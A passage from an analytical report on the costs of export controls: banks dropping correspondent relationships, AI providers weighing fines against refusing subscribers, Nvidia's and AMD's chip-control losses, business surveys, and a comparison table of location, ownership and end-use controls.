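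Whole countries have had similar trouble. Banks send money abroad through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for them in other countries. In 2020, Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, found from payment records that the number of active correspondent banks had fallen by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments had grown. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak government and poor controls on criminal money. The rules were only part of the reason. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profit was the main factor, since checking a small customer in a risky place can cost a bank more than it earns from that customer.

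AI suppliers face a similar trade-off. The maximum civil fine under the export control statute is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A chatbot subscriber brings in $240 a year. If the government found every violation and always imposed the $374,000 fine, a provider would lose money on any group in which more than about one subscriber in 1,560 was barred. Real fines are rarer and often smaller, but a provider still loses little by refusing a doubtful subscriber. Anthropic made an extreme version of the same choice in June 2026, when it shut off two models for everyone.

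There is some evidence that exporters behave this way. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. Some may have expected the controls to widen, so the finding doesn't prove that they dropped those customers to avoid paying for checks.

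Universities could face the same pressure if the government required licenses for access to models or rented computing. *AI Export Controls*, a 2024 paper from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argued that universities would need licenses for their foreign students under the deemed export rule. A computer science department with students from thirty countries might find it simpler to exclude all foreign students from a project. The paper addressed bills that have not become law and did not estimate the cost.

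A customer who is wrongly refused usually can't show how much harm the refusal did. A company that loses a sale can report the amount to its shareholders, but a hospital that was refused a security tool has no comparable figure. As a result, governments probably underestimate the harm to customers.

### Sales lost to chip controls

Company filings give the most reliable figures for lost business, because companies can be penalized under securities law for false ones. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use, but recorded $4.5 billion after finding other uses for some of the materials. It also reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.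 AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million for a similar chip.

Unlike the charges, which are accounting facts, the lost sales are estimates of what customers would have bought, and they overstate the lasting damage. Nvidia's suppliers can make only a limited number of chips, so they can often use capacity that no longer goes to China to make chips for other customers. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 to $17.1 billion three years later, even though controls were in force for most of that time. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 26 to 13 percent over the same period because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

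Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, estimated the cost of one ownership-based restriction in an October 2025 filing. It told investors that the Affiliates Rule would cut its revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 2 percent, in the coming fiscal year. The government suspended the rule a few weeks later, so the forecast was never tested.

Surveys cover more companies but are less reliable. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 73 percent of respondents said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of license delays, and 36 percent reported losing at least tens of millions of dollars. The council represents American companies that do business in China. Only 31 took part in the survey, according to China Daily's *License delays taking toll on US companies* (2026).

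The council's larger survey gives a lower figure. Of 175 companies, nearly half said that export controls or sanctions affected them, and about 61 percent of those, or a little under 30 percent of all respondents, had lost sales to Chinese competitors, according to Seth in *US firms pay price*. Companies waiting for licenses had the most reason to answer the smaller survey, which may explain its much higher figure.

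### Whether the losses help Chinese suppliers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent, and that the controls had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own products. On this view, whenever Nvidia cannot sell a chip, Huawei or another Chinese maker gets the order and spends the profit on developing a better one. The US-China Business Council's *Member Survey 2026* (2026) likewise argues that controls on American exports in general work less well when competitors can "readily backfill" the orders.

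Chinese chip companies have gained customers. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, reported revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, more than forty times the figure a year earlier. But that was still far less than Nvidia's revenue from China in its previous fiscal year, which was $17 billion.

Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese chipmakers had enough customers but too few factories. If Huawei's output in 2025 was as small as Kessler told Congress, it could not have made more chips that year even with another million orders. The Chinese government had also been paying to replace foreign chips since well before 2022, and in 2026 it held back American H200s that Washington had approved. It would probably have supported Huawei even if Nvidia had been free to sell in China.

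Over ten years, as in Microsoft's argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, the extra orders could help pay for new factories. How soon those factories open depends partly on whether their owners can buy the machines, which companies outside the United States also make. Nordqvist (2026), in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*, describes a National Bureau of Economic Research paper by Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão. The economists combined licensing data with a model of international trade and estimated that joint controls cut a target's imports substantially more than American controls alone. The commercial cost depended on where else buyers could find the product and its parts.

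The result comes from a model covering many products, so it isn't conclusive for AI chips, but it suggests that the United States gives up sales for less benefit when it alone restricts goods that other countries also make. BIS acknowledges in its annual report that allied controls on chipmaking equipment still don't match its own. In the CSIS survey, 88 percent of companies said that foreign competitors made comparable products. Few could have said that about the best AI chips in 2022. If Chinese chips continue to improve, each lost sale will delay China less than it did then.

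### The costs side by side

The table compares the three bases. "Data" means a published measurement or accounting figure, sometimes for banks rather than AI. "Forecast" means an agency's or company's prediction, and "judgment" means an inference from the evidence above. The entries can't be added up because they cover different companies and years.

| Basis | Agency's work | Supplier's checks | Lawful business lost | Harmless customers refused |
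|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Low at the border, high if officers follow the goods (judgment); 1,840 visits of all kinds in fiscal 2025 (data) | Almost nothing per lookup, repeated for each shipment or connection (judgment) | Probably the largest (judgment); $4.5 billion charge at Nvidia over the H20 (data) | Potentially everyone harmless in a listed country (judgment); banks have withdrawn from risky countries (data) |
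| Ownership | Low, because sellers do the tracing (judgment); 245 more license applications a year from the Affiliates Rule (forecast) | Roughly $1,500 to $3,000 per review at banks (data, from a software seller), repeated as shares change hands | About $600 million in a year at Applied Materials (forecast) | Harmless subsidiaries, and buyers whose owners are hard to trace (judgment) |
| End use | High for each case, because a visit rarely reveals the use (judgment) | High, because observation never stops (judgment); reporting suspicious activity took nearly 30 percent of compliance costs at 11 banks (data) | Smallest if suppliers can tell good uses from bad (judgment) | Few among chip buyers, possibly thousands among chatbot users (judgment, from invented numbers) |
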